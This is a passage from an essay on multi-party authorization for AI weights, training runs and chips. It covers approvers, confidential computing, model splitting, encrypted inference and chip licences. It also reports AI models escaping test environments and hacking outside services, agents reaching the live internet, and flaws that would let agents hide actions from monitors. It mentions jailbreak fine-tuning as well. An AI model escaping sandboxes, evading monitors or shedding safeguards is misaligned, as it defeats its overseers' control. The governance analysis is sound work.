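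Some successes are also documented. In 2016, hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York false orders to move nearly $1 billion from the account of Bangladesh's central bank. Reuters reported that a bank handling one of the transfers noticed "fandation" instead of "foundation" in the recipient's name and asked about it. Officials in Bangladesh then stopped that payment, which was worth about $20 million. The thieves still got $81 million through the Philippines. The bank that caught the mistake worked for neither the sender nor the recipient, and it could hold the money while it waited for an answer.

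The crew at Barksdale also made a successful check, although only after the flight. The internet's root key has been used in regular signing ceremonies since 2010 without any publicly known misuse. But cameras, auditors and locked rooms also protect the key, so we can't tell how much of that record is due to the keyholders.

### When a second approver helps

An approver should gain nothing from saying yes. Weisel and Shalvi's fixed payment removed much of the reason to lie, though some participants still lied. AI keyholders would therefore need a salary that does not depend on their decisions, with no bonus for a successful launch and no shares in the company asking for approval. They should also have something to lose if they knowingly approve an abuse.

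Schikora's results suggest that making approvers vote before they talk is not enough. If the officials' first choices had been final, corrupt deals would have succeeded 24% of the time with full bribes and 22% with split ones, close to the 25% for a single official. The officials might have chosen differently if they had known those choices were final. Early votes would have stopped the pair from making matters worse, but the second official would still have added almost no protection, because both wanted the money.

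Keyholders need to talk, since one may have noticed a danger that the others missed. A reasonable compromise is for each to record a vote and the reasons for it before hearing from the others. They could then freely change a yes to a no, but an outside reviewer would examine any change from no to yes.

Approvers also need to be able to refuse without suffering too much socially. In a study by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could cheat for money, and a leader could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent. A second study found that leaders gained these benefits when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense. An approver who asks hard questions may therefore become unpopular with the people she ought to question. Rules that require the same questions every time make her job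 easier, because asking them doesn't look like an accusation.

Keyholders should not serve together indefinitely. In KPMG's cases, fraudsters who colluded tended to be more senior and to have worked at the company longer than those who acted alone. Andrighetto and colleagues note that this fits experimental work on rotating staff to prevent corruption. But frequent rotation would also remove the people who know what a normal request looks like, and Minot is an example of what can happen when expertise is lost. Replacing one or two members at a time would keep some experience on the committee while making long alliances harder.

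A second approver also needs time, an independent source of information and a manageable number of requests. A committee that reviews ten major training runs a year can ask its own experts about each one, but one that receives 200 requests a week will approve most of them on trust. For routine matters, logs and random audits are probably better than requiring another approval.

Bellovin's advice to put a lock on the one path that every use must take also applies to approvals. xAI had a review process and Microsoft had a safety board, but the change at xAI and the test at Microsoft could go ahead without their approval. Replacing weak approvers with brave, independent ones would achieve little in such an organization until it closed the routes that bypass approval.

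## How would it apply to model weights?

Keyholders can encrypt a file of model weights with a key divided among them, but a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Anyone who copies the decrypted weights can run the model without the key. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

A popular model runs around the clock on many machines, so decrypted copies exist in many places. Encrypting the stored file protects only backups and models that nobody is using. To control a model in use, keyholders need a way to let a computer run it without letting the computer's owner take the weights. Researchers have tried protected hardware, splitting the model between several parties, and cryptography that computes on encrypted numbers. Only protected hardware is both fast enough for large models and reasonably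 hard to defeat, and it is weakest against a government that controls the building that houses it.

### Four kinds of permission

A request to "use the model" could mean reading, running or altering the weights, or running them without safeguards. Approval for one should not imply approval for the others.

Permission to read or copy the weights should require the most approvals, because keyholders can't take it back. Few people have a good reason to ask for it. Even moving a model to a new data centre doesn't require anyone to see the decrypted file.

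Keyholders can permit a model to run only for a certain period, group of users or number of requests, and they can withdraw that permission later. They could not approve each question separately for a chatbot with millions of users, so they would have to approve the service as a whole.

Altering a model can cost very little, and multi-party authorization needs to cover each altered version too. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to stop refusing many harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

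Removing a model's safeguards may not require changing its weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses separate programs called classifiers to block requests and answers that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. If an employee switched the classifiers off, the weights would stay the same. Keyholders therefore have to approve the whole system, including its filters and written instructions.

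A two-person rule for copying weights would not have stopped the chief executive who wanted an unguarded model for a long weekend, because she needed only this last permission.

### Sending the key only to an approved program

Confidential computing could let keyholders decide which program gets to use the weights. The process might work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the keyholders each take a share of the key.
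2. Someone who wants to run the model sends the keyholders the exact program, including its filters and limits. A mathematical function turns the program into a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The keyholders' experts inspect the program. If enough keyholders agree, they sign an approval that contains the fingerprint and an expiry date.
4. A protected area of a chip loads the program, calculates its fingerprint and signs a report with a secret key that belongs to the chip. This step is known as remote attestation.
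5. The keyholders' computers compare the report with the approval. If the two match, they send their shares, encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
6. The protected area rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and runs the program. The machine's owner can't see the weights.

The fingerprint proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the experts missed a hidden command to save the weights to a disk, every later check would still succeed. The approvers at Bybit failed in a similar way when they signed a transaction they had misunderstood. Keyholders could reduce the risk by approving a few short programs, publishing the code and reusing it for years.

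This protection slows models only slightly. Allen and colleagues report that confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips slows a version of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. The delay comes from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the AI chip. Several companies already sell such services, mainly to hide customers' prompts from whoever runs the machines. No leading developer appears to have used one to make its own access to weights depend on outside keyholders.

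The keyholders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues warn that a spy agency working with a manufacturer could produce valid reports for a fake machine, and the keyholders' computers would then send the key to that machine. Honest manufacturers also make mistakes. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets from some Intel processors and forge reports using software alone.

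The parties would also have to trust whoever guards the building. The protected areas in current server chips keep out hostile software, but their designers gave up some resistance to physical attack to protect far more memory at low cost. These chips encrypt identical data the same way every time. An attack called TEE.Fail exploits this by placing a device between the processor and its memory.

This hardware would probably stop an engineer who had a weekend and no tools, but a government that occupied the data centre would have time, specialists and perhaps legal power over the chip maker.

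The developer could also bypass the keyholders. If it trained the model on ordinary machines, it had the weights before they were encrypted, and nobody can prove that it deleted every copy. The dealer who sees a whole key before dividing it poses the same problem. To prevent this, the protection would have to begin during training, inside the same kind of hardware.

### Splitting the model

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which performs a calculation and passes the result to the next. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving different layers to different parties, so that no one could run or train the model without every party's consent.

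Suppose Alice holds a model's first layer and Bob holds the rest. To run the model, Alice puts the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also measures the error and sends Alice the information she needs to adjust her layer. Splitting the model this way adds hardly any computation.

The arrangement is secure only if Bob can't easily replace Alice's layer. In what Martic and colleagues call the model completion problem, an attacker has all the training data and part of a trained model, and tries to recover the original performance through more training. They measure the difficulty as the amount of training this takes with the fastest method available, as a fraction of the original training. A score of 0 means that recovery takes no more training, and 1 means that it takes as much as starting again.

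Researchers trained two image-recognition networks and three systems that play video games, then wiped part of each, often a single layer, and retrained it. Both image networks needed about 40% of their original training to recover fully.

The number of missing weights made little difference. In one of the game systems, early layers were harder to replace than later ones. The game systems were generally harder to repair than the image networks, because a damaged system has to rediscover good moves before it can learn from them. One of these systems became much easier to repair when the researchers gave it a record of games played by the intact version.

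For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 40% would be $400 million. That would deter most thieves, but a state might gladly pay it. The cost could also be much lower, because Martic and colleagues tried only a few methods and an attacker needs only one faster method. An attacker also doesn't have to recover all of the model's performance. One of the image networks, ResNet50, regained much of its performance at little cost. It has shortcuts that carry information past some layers, so each layer matters less. Large language models have similar shortcuts.

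Later work gives more reason to doubt that withholding a layer would protect a language model. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers from some models and, after a little retraining, found only small losses on question-answering tests. Other abilities may suffer more, but if a model can do without those layers, the party that holds them has little power to veto its use.

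Each approved run also helps the attacker. Bob sees what Alice's layer sends him, and if he supplied the input himself, he can use the pair as an example for training a replacement for her layer. He could collect millions of examples this way.

Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, spread the layers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights over computers connected by the internet. The model's owner kept the first and last layers and sent the middle ones to outside servers without telling them which layers they had. Three servers repeated each piece of work so that the owner could catch a wrong answer. Speed fell from about 40 tokens a second to about one when the middle layers were on two sets of servers. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

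Shrestha and colleagues claim that the weights are safe as long as one server is honest, because the others can't assemble the whole model. They ignore the possibility that the other servers could train a replacement for the missing piece. Their design also protects the owner from the servers, whereas multi-party authorization would have to restrain the owner, who still has the whole model.

Attackers have since broken related schemes. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) cites attacks that recovered weights a developer had tried to hide by shuffling them, and others that reconstructed a user's input from the numbers passed between the parts of a split model. Splitting might still delay a thief, but relying on it against a government would be reckless.

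### Calculating with hidden numbers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties run a model together without any of them seeing its weights. Suppose one weight is 6, and two keyholders have shares of 14 and 9, which add up to 6 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by 3, each keyholder multiplies their own share by 3 modulo 17. They get 8 and 10, which add up to 1 modulo 17. Multiplying the weight directly gives the same result, since 6 × 3 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17.

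The parties can quickly multiply a secret number by a public one, but multiplying two secret numbers requires them to exchange data. Operations other than adding and multiplying, such as turning a model's scores into probabilities, take several rounds of messages. A language model repeats these operations in every layer for every token it writes.

Homomorphic encryption avoids most of the messages between computers because one computer does the calculation, using encrypted numbers. Decrypting the result gives roughly the same answer as calculating with the original numbers. The keyholders could split the decryption key among themselves, so that nobody could read an answer until enough of them helped. But each multiplication reduces how much more calculation can be done on the encrypted numbers, so the computer has to keep refreshing them, which is slow.

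Homomorphic encryption is getting faster quickly. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) reported that a Llama model took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100 chip. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) used a different method and reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover only processing the prompt, and writing an answer would take longer.

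These systems encrypt the user's prompt but leave the weights readable on the server, so they don't yet do what keyholders would need. Encrypting the weights as well would require more computation.

Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for running language models under encryption, most of which hide both prompts and weights. The largest model anyone had run in full with conventional methods had 13 billion weights, a record that had stood since 2024. Das and colleagues also projected what running a model with 70 billion weights would require. The next table applies their projections to a 650-token answer (roughly 500 words) and assumes an ordinary computer takes 0.03 seconds per token.

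| How the model runs | Time per token | 650-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing | 0.03 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Confidential computing | almost the same | about 20 seconds |
| Two computers and a dealer (SIGMA) | 115 seconds | 21 hours |
| Three computers (PUMA) | 27 minutes | 12 days |
| Two computers, with some homomorphic encryption (BumbleBee) | 2.3 hours | 62 days |
| Homomorphic encryption, one request at a time (NEXUS) | 4 hours | 108 days |

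Even the 21 hours for SIGMA is too low, because it leaves out about 1.4 terabytes of preparatory data, which would take around 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. The time for NEXUS falls to about 7.6 minutes per token if it handles 32 requests together. These are projections from different machines and smaller models, so the ranking could easily change, but Das and colleagues put the general penalty at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

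Better methods will narrow the gap. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the running time of a small language model by about a quarter compared with SIGMA. The same reduction would still leave the larger model at about 85 seconds per token. A committee might accept that speed for a short answer to one grave question, but it would be too slow for any commercial service.

These methods don't depend on an honest chip maker, but multi-party computation does depend on the keyholders not secretly pooling their shares, and SIGMA also needs a dealer who doesn't help either side cheat. Anyone with enough shares of a homomorphic key could decrypt the weights as well as the answers. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that everyone follows the procedure, though participants may try to learn more than they should. Only four clearly defend against participants who break the rules. Keyholders chosen because they distrust one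 another would need that stronger protection, which takes more computation.

For now, the sensible course is to use cryptography for the key and the approvals, and protected hardware for the model itself.

### What developers do now

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two-party authorization for access to model weights. This was one of more than 100 controls under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For example, copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at a billion bits per second but 18 days at ten million, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

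OpenAI wrote in 2024 that several people had to approve before anyone was given access to the storage that held its research models' weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities. Its 2025 versions state those recommendations using security levels devised at RAND, an American research institute.

Those levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author, the report lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers they should stop. The first should stop amateurs, and the third criminal syndicates and many insiders. The fifth, SL5, should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

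Others have since tried to turn SL5 into a working standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies and people who run data centres. The project covers physical security, insiders and suppliers as well as hacking. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach that level in the United States.

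### Do the controls bind executives?

Developers designed these controls to stop theft, but the head of a company doesn't need to steal its model. A firm could reach SL5 while its chief executive kept sole authority over how to use the weights. Just as permissive action links strengthened presidents, better security would strengthen her position, because fewer colleagues could copy, leak or examine the model without her permission.

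Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 standard mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also promised controls against "basic" insiders, but it put sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state out of scope. It counted people as sophisticated insiders if they had access to systems that process the weights or could request it, which would probably include senior executives. Anthropic has said it will improve its protection against such insiders, but it did not promise that the standard would stop them.

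Anthropic's announcement doesn't require either of the two approvers to come from outside the company, so both may be people the chief executive can dismiss. The chief executive also may not need access to the weights as the rule defines it. Asking for an internal version of the model with its classifiers switched off might be enough, and the two-party rule for weights might not apply to that request.

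These controls therefore bind ordinary staff. They probably also make an executive's abuse harder to hide, since someone else has to approve or carry out an unusual request. There is no good public evidence that they could stop an executive who insisted. A company could make them more convincing by extending two-party approval to unguarded use, naming the senior people it covers, and sending a record of every exception to someone those people can't dismiss.

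### Getting a similar model without the key

A ruler who can't get the keyholders' approval may be able to use a different model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable computers can run these open-weight models or train away their safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. That gap changes with every major release and varies between tasks.

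A three-month lead might not matter for writing propaganda or sorting through intercepted messages, which older models can already do. It could matter a great deal in hacking or weapons research if progress were fast enough for one generation of models to overwhelm the defences built against the last. Multi-party authorization for weights is therefore most useful for the few models that are clearly ahead. Publishing weights weakens this control, but it also makes access to powerful AI less exclusive, which partly relieves the problem the control was meant to address.

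Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, is another way to get around a two-person rule on copying weights, because it only requires permission to run the original model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. Keyholders can limit the number of requests and watch for suspicious patterns, but another model can always learn something from a useful model's answers.

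A government could also train a new model from scratch if it had the right people. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier security framework to the techniques behind AI progress and identifies 44 ways to attack them. Weights are a file that a company can keep in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. A k-of-n threshold can't stop researchers from sharing what they remember.

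All of these alternatives still require computing power. A stolen or imitated model can't replace a large workforce until its new owner has enough chips to run many copies, and a rival built from scratch also needs chips for training.

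## How would it apply to training runs and computing power?

Keyholders could control training runs by controlling chips, because nobody can train a leading AI model without a great many of them. A large run is hard to hide, so keyholders could require approval beforehand, and it lasts weeks or months, so they could also withdraw approval partway through. So far, though, AI companies approve their own runs under their own rules, and chips that need a licence from several authorities exist only as a design.

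### Why chips are easier to control than software

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. If a modern AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a company with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, while a company with 1,000 would need almost eight years.

Anyone can copy software and send it abroad in minutes, but 100,000 chips fill large buildings and, at 700 watts each, draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. The chips are also hard to make, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He argues that governments could verify compliance with a limit on training through a handful of large companies, without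 monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

Aguirre wants to prevent AI that nobody can control. He would cap the total computing behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP a second (about 250,000 of the chips in the example). Governments could adjust both numbers later. A cap forbids any larger run, whereas multi-party authorization would allow one if enough keyholders approved. The two could be combined by requiring multi-party authorization to raise the cap.

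### Why a fixed threshold wears out

A rule that applies above a certain number of operations becomes less useful each year. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that pace, a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations with an eighth as many. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms might require lowering the cap. He adds that faster chips would make ever smaller clusters subject to it, and eventually perhaps single chips.

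Training has also changed. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing a program, and a grader's scores determine how its weights change. RL used to be a small final step, but when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much computing power as pre-training. Based on that chart, a licence that covered only pre-training would have missed roughly half the computing power used in training.

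RL is also easier to spread out, because much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which separate machines can do without constantly exchanging data. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used RL on computers scattered around the world to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. It had earlier pre-trained a smaller model across three continents. Both were far smaller than the leading models, and a company that divided its run among ten sites would still need all 100,000 chips. A licence should therefore apply to the chips a run uses, wherever they are housed.

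Regulators could instead count "effective compute", which also accounts for improvements in algorithms. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. But unlike the number of operations, which a chip can count, algorithmic improvement has to be estimated, and the developer knows far more about it than any regulator.

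Compute licensing can cover the largest training runs at any given time, but it can't stop someone from reaching the same capability two years later with a fraction of the chips. That is a serious flaw if the aim is to keep a dangerous capability from everyone. It matters less if the aim is to keep power dispersed, because the main danger then is one group getting far ahead of the rest, and that group will probably be using the most computing power.

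### More computing power, more signatures

Forethought suggests that the more computing power a project inside an AI company uses, the more people should have to approve it and the deeper its review should be. Large projects are more likely to produce a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect, or a powerful model without safeguards.

Forethought gives no numbers, but a company could, for example, let researchers start anything that uses less than 0.1% of its chips, require approval from another team up to 5%, and require approval from outside directors and an auditor above that. Few requests would reach the top level, so the people there could read each one properly. The company would have to add up the computing used for a model and its earlier versions. Otherwise, a manager could split one large project into fifty small ones and avoid senior review.

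Some dangerous work, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, uses so little computing power that it needs its own rule. Forethought also discusses research that could be either honest or harmful, such as deliberately giving a model a secret loyalty to see whether auditors can find it. An AI system could refuse to help until several people sign off, or it could help by default while the company logs the work and reviews it later. Logging takes less effort, but a later review can't undo what someone has already done with the model.

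All of these are written policies that the company could drop, so Forethought also proposes contracts that would give both the government and the company a veto over particularly dangerous projects, and regulation that would require approval before certain developments. Current law doesn't go that far. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, but doesn't need permission to continue. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

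### A board that can refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. She takes no position on whether it should. In her design, Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or forbid training at each new level of computing power.

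The project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. They would need one before and after pre-training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or computing power. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it would stop, because nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's.

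| Decision | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Halt a run immediately | Any concerned member of the technical staff, or the president |
| Keep it halted | Increasingly senior people, and finally the board |
| Pass a checkpoint or restart after a pause | The board, by a supermajority |
| Change reporting rules or adopt new tests | The board, by a simple majority |

One person could stop a training run, but many would have to approve starting one, because a wrongful start might be impossible to reverse. A saboteur could abuse the power to halt, so anyone who wanted a pause of more than about an hour would need a senior colleague's agreement. A designated official would carry out each halt. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping that official away from the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to talk people out of stopping it.

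She bases the board's membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Under a simple majority, three members of the president's party could approve a training run by themselves. If a supermajority meant four of five, at least one vote would have to come from outside that party.

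The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI board's decisions would be binding. But Hastings-Woodhouse limits those decisions as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic questions to other officials. This keeps a small group of experts from running foreign policy. The board could therefore certify a model as safe and have no say if the president then used it against his opponents. She puts concentration of power outside the scope of her report. A board meant to prevent such concentration would need to vote on how the government used the model, as well as on whether to train it.

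### Who stopped OpenAI's training, and who restarted it

OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in 2026 and restarted it both times. There is no public sign that it needed an outsider's consent for any of these decisions.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI then found early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training for its latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the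 large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

The August post describes new monitoring and security in detail but does not mention asking anyone outside the company for approval. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the main safety document, which contains the rules for judging its models. Even if the old version had forbidden a run that OpenAI wanted, the company could have changed the rule.

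The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

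The public learned of the restart three weeks later, from OpenAI's post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The day before that post, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses from a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) noted that they had not verified this. If the restart had required their signatures, they could have insisted on checking the fixes before training resumed.

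On 28 September, between the September pause and the October restart, OpenAI proposed something closer to multi-party authorization. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI is harder to assess than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

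The proposed procedure has some good features. A second employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, then review the case. Each of them can veto the run, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent safety alert in time.

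Stopping a run may not undo its effects, because the model may already have produced training data or grades for other models. OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

Requiring unanimous consent to start and only one vote to stop would be an excellent rule if the reviewers were independent. But they all work for OpenAI, so they resemble the two subordinates who had to approve their chief executive's weekend project. A board committee can read the safety case, but the guidelines do not list it among those with a veto. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also cover only RL training, not the use of finished models.

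By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the board's safety committee. The word "may" leaves the people who want to proceed some room to decide whether anyone else reviews the decision.

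OpenAI has proposed common international standards for the industry, but explicitly not a system for licensing or approving models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

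In December, OpenAI went further and called for limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before continuing. The proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how to pass the first check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from ai-today.org. OpenAI rightly argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Executives deciding whether to veto their own company's training run would face the same pressure.

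The pauses show that a company can stop its largest training runs, repair its systems and start again within weeks, so a keyholder's order to stop would not have to destroy a project. No one outside OpenAI could have given such an order.

### A chip that needs a licence

Under a technical lock on training, chips would stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed such a system. That year James Petrie described a version that manufacturers could add to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware.

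Neither design requires several keyholders, but they are easy to add. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 100,000 chips, and the law requires approval from six of nine authorities. The developer sends each authority the chips' serial numbers, the number of operations it needs, the training program, a description of the data and a safety case. Each authority's own experts examine the request. If at least six authorities agree, they jointly sign a licence using a threshold signature.

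The signed licence lists the chips and how many operations each may perform. It also includes a one-time number from each chip, so that nobody can use the same licence twice. Every chip stores the public key that matches the authorities' signature. Before starting, the chip checks the signature, its serial number and the one-time number, and it will not run at full speed if any of them is wrong. The method is known as offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection. A technician can carry the licence into a sealed data centre on a memory stick.

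The chip counts down its allowance as it works. This is safer than an expiry date, since the owner might be able to set back the clock. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically until it gets a new licence. The authorities can test the partly trained model before they sign again. They can end the run by refusing to sign, without having to send a command that the developer might block.

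Shorter licences give the authorities more control but cause more delays. A 90-day run would need three monthly licences or thirteen weekly ones. In the earlier example of nine keyholders who were each reachable 90% of the time, at least six were available for 99.2% of requests. If requests are independent, the chance that at least one stalls during the run is about 2.5% with monthly licences and about 10% with weekly ones.

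A simple licence limits only how much a chip computes, so a developer could get approval for a medical model and use the allowance to train a hacking model. To prevent this, the chip would also have to check the program. Aguirre describes "attested training", in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used to train a model.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more ambitious device in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). A separate processor beside the AI chip would monitor how the chip was used and enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip. The rules would be software, so the parties could change them as AI changed without replacing the chips.

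Most chip buyers should never have to apply for permission. Aguirre lists another possible control, in which each chip can connect only to an approved set of others. For example, if a university's chips could connect only in groups of 64, the university could use them freely, but nobody could easily combine thousands of them for a large training run.

### What exists in 2026

| Feature | Status |
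|---|---|
| Chip runs only firmware signed by its maker | On the market |
| Chip proves which program is running | On the market |
| Maker unlocks extra features after sale | On the market for some server processors |
| Software estimates where a chip is | Developed by Nvidia, optional for customers |
| Chip stops when its licence runs out | Design for existing chips |
| Separate processor enforces agreed rules | Proposal and early research |
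| Licence needs signatures from k of n authorities | Proposal |

Experts differ on how much work remains. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Petrie thought Nvidia's H100 chip probably had the necessary security features, and that manufacturers could introduce firmware licensing within about a year. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both tamper-proof hardware and the enforcement of computing limits as unsolved problems, and describes many of the tools it surveys as "hypothetical and speculative".

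These views are compatible because they concern different opponents. Petrie conceded that someone with physical access could attack his firmware lock, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive. An early version might therefore restrain a company that wanted to stay in business. But a government with its own laboratories and months to spare would only need to find one repeatable way to break the lock.

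American chip bills have focused more narrowly on exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location before they could be exported, mainly to catch smuggling to China, and would have the government study further security features. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block certain chip exports, much as it can with arms sales. That would make Congress a second approver for those exports, alongside the president, but neither bill would require anyone's approval for a training run in the United States.

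Nvidia has publicly opposed building "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit them. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 to explain suspected back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied installing any. Foreign buyers have good reason to distrust a lock on their chips if only the US government can open it.

### Who controls the licence?

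Whoever can refuse a licence can switch off other people's computers. A president with the only signing key could approve his own training runs and let his opponents' licences run out. This would give him something like a permissive action link for a whole industry, centralizing power in much the same way. Reuel and colleagues add that hardware for monitoring the largest developers could also be used to spy on individuals who use such chips legitimately.

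Dividing the signing key among the nine authorities would stop the president from approving his own run or blocking a rival's by himself, but it is not enough. At present, only a chip's maker signs its firmware. A government that could compel the maker could have it install firmware with a different public key, and the chip would then run without the authorities' licences. The chip must therefore accept only updates that carry both the maker's signature and the authorities' signatures.

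Changing the rules should probably take more signatures than licensing a training run. With nine authorities, a run might need six signatures and a rule change eight, though two authorities could then block the repair of a serious flaw. Requiring eight signatures only to loosen the rules, and six to tighten them, would make some flaws easier to fix, but it would also let six authorities abuse the process by writing a tighter rule to shut down one unpopular company.

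Expiring licences also give power to authorities that refuse to renew them. If renewal requires approval from six of nine authorities, any four can stop every licensed run in the country, perhaps to extract a favour. The best protection is to require licences only for the largest training runs. Hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses should be able to run finished models without approval. A ruler who controlled four authorities could then delay new models but not shut down the economy.

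The factory is another weak point, because a maker could secretly leave the lock out of some chips. If 1% of a shipment lacked it, inspectors who took apart 300 chips at random would find at least one about 95% of the time. Inspectors would miss unlocked chips that the maker had sent straight to a military warehouse, so they would also need the factory's production records. Chips sold before any such law would have no lock unless their owners agreed to install one, and those chips would remain useful for years.

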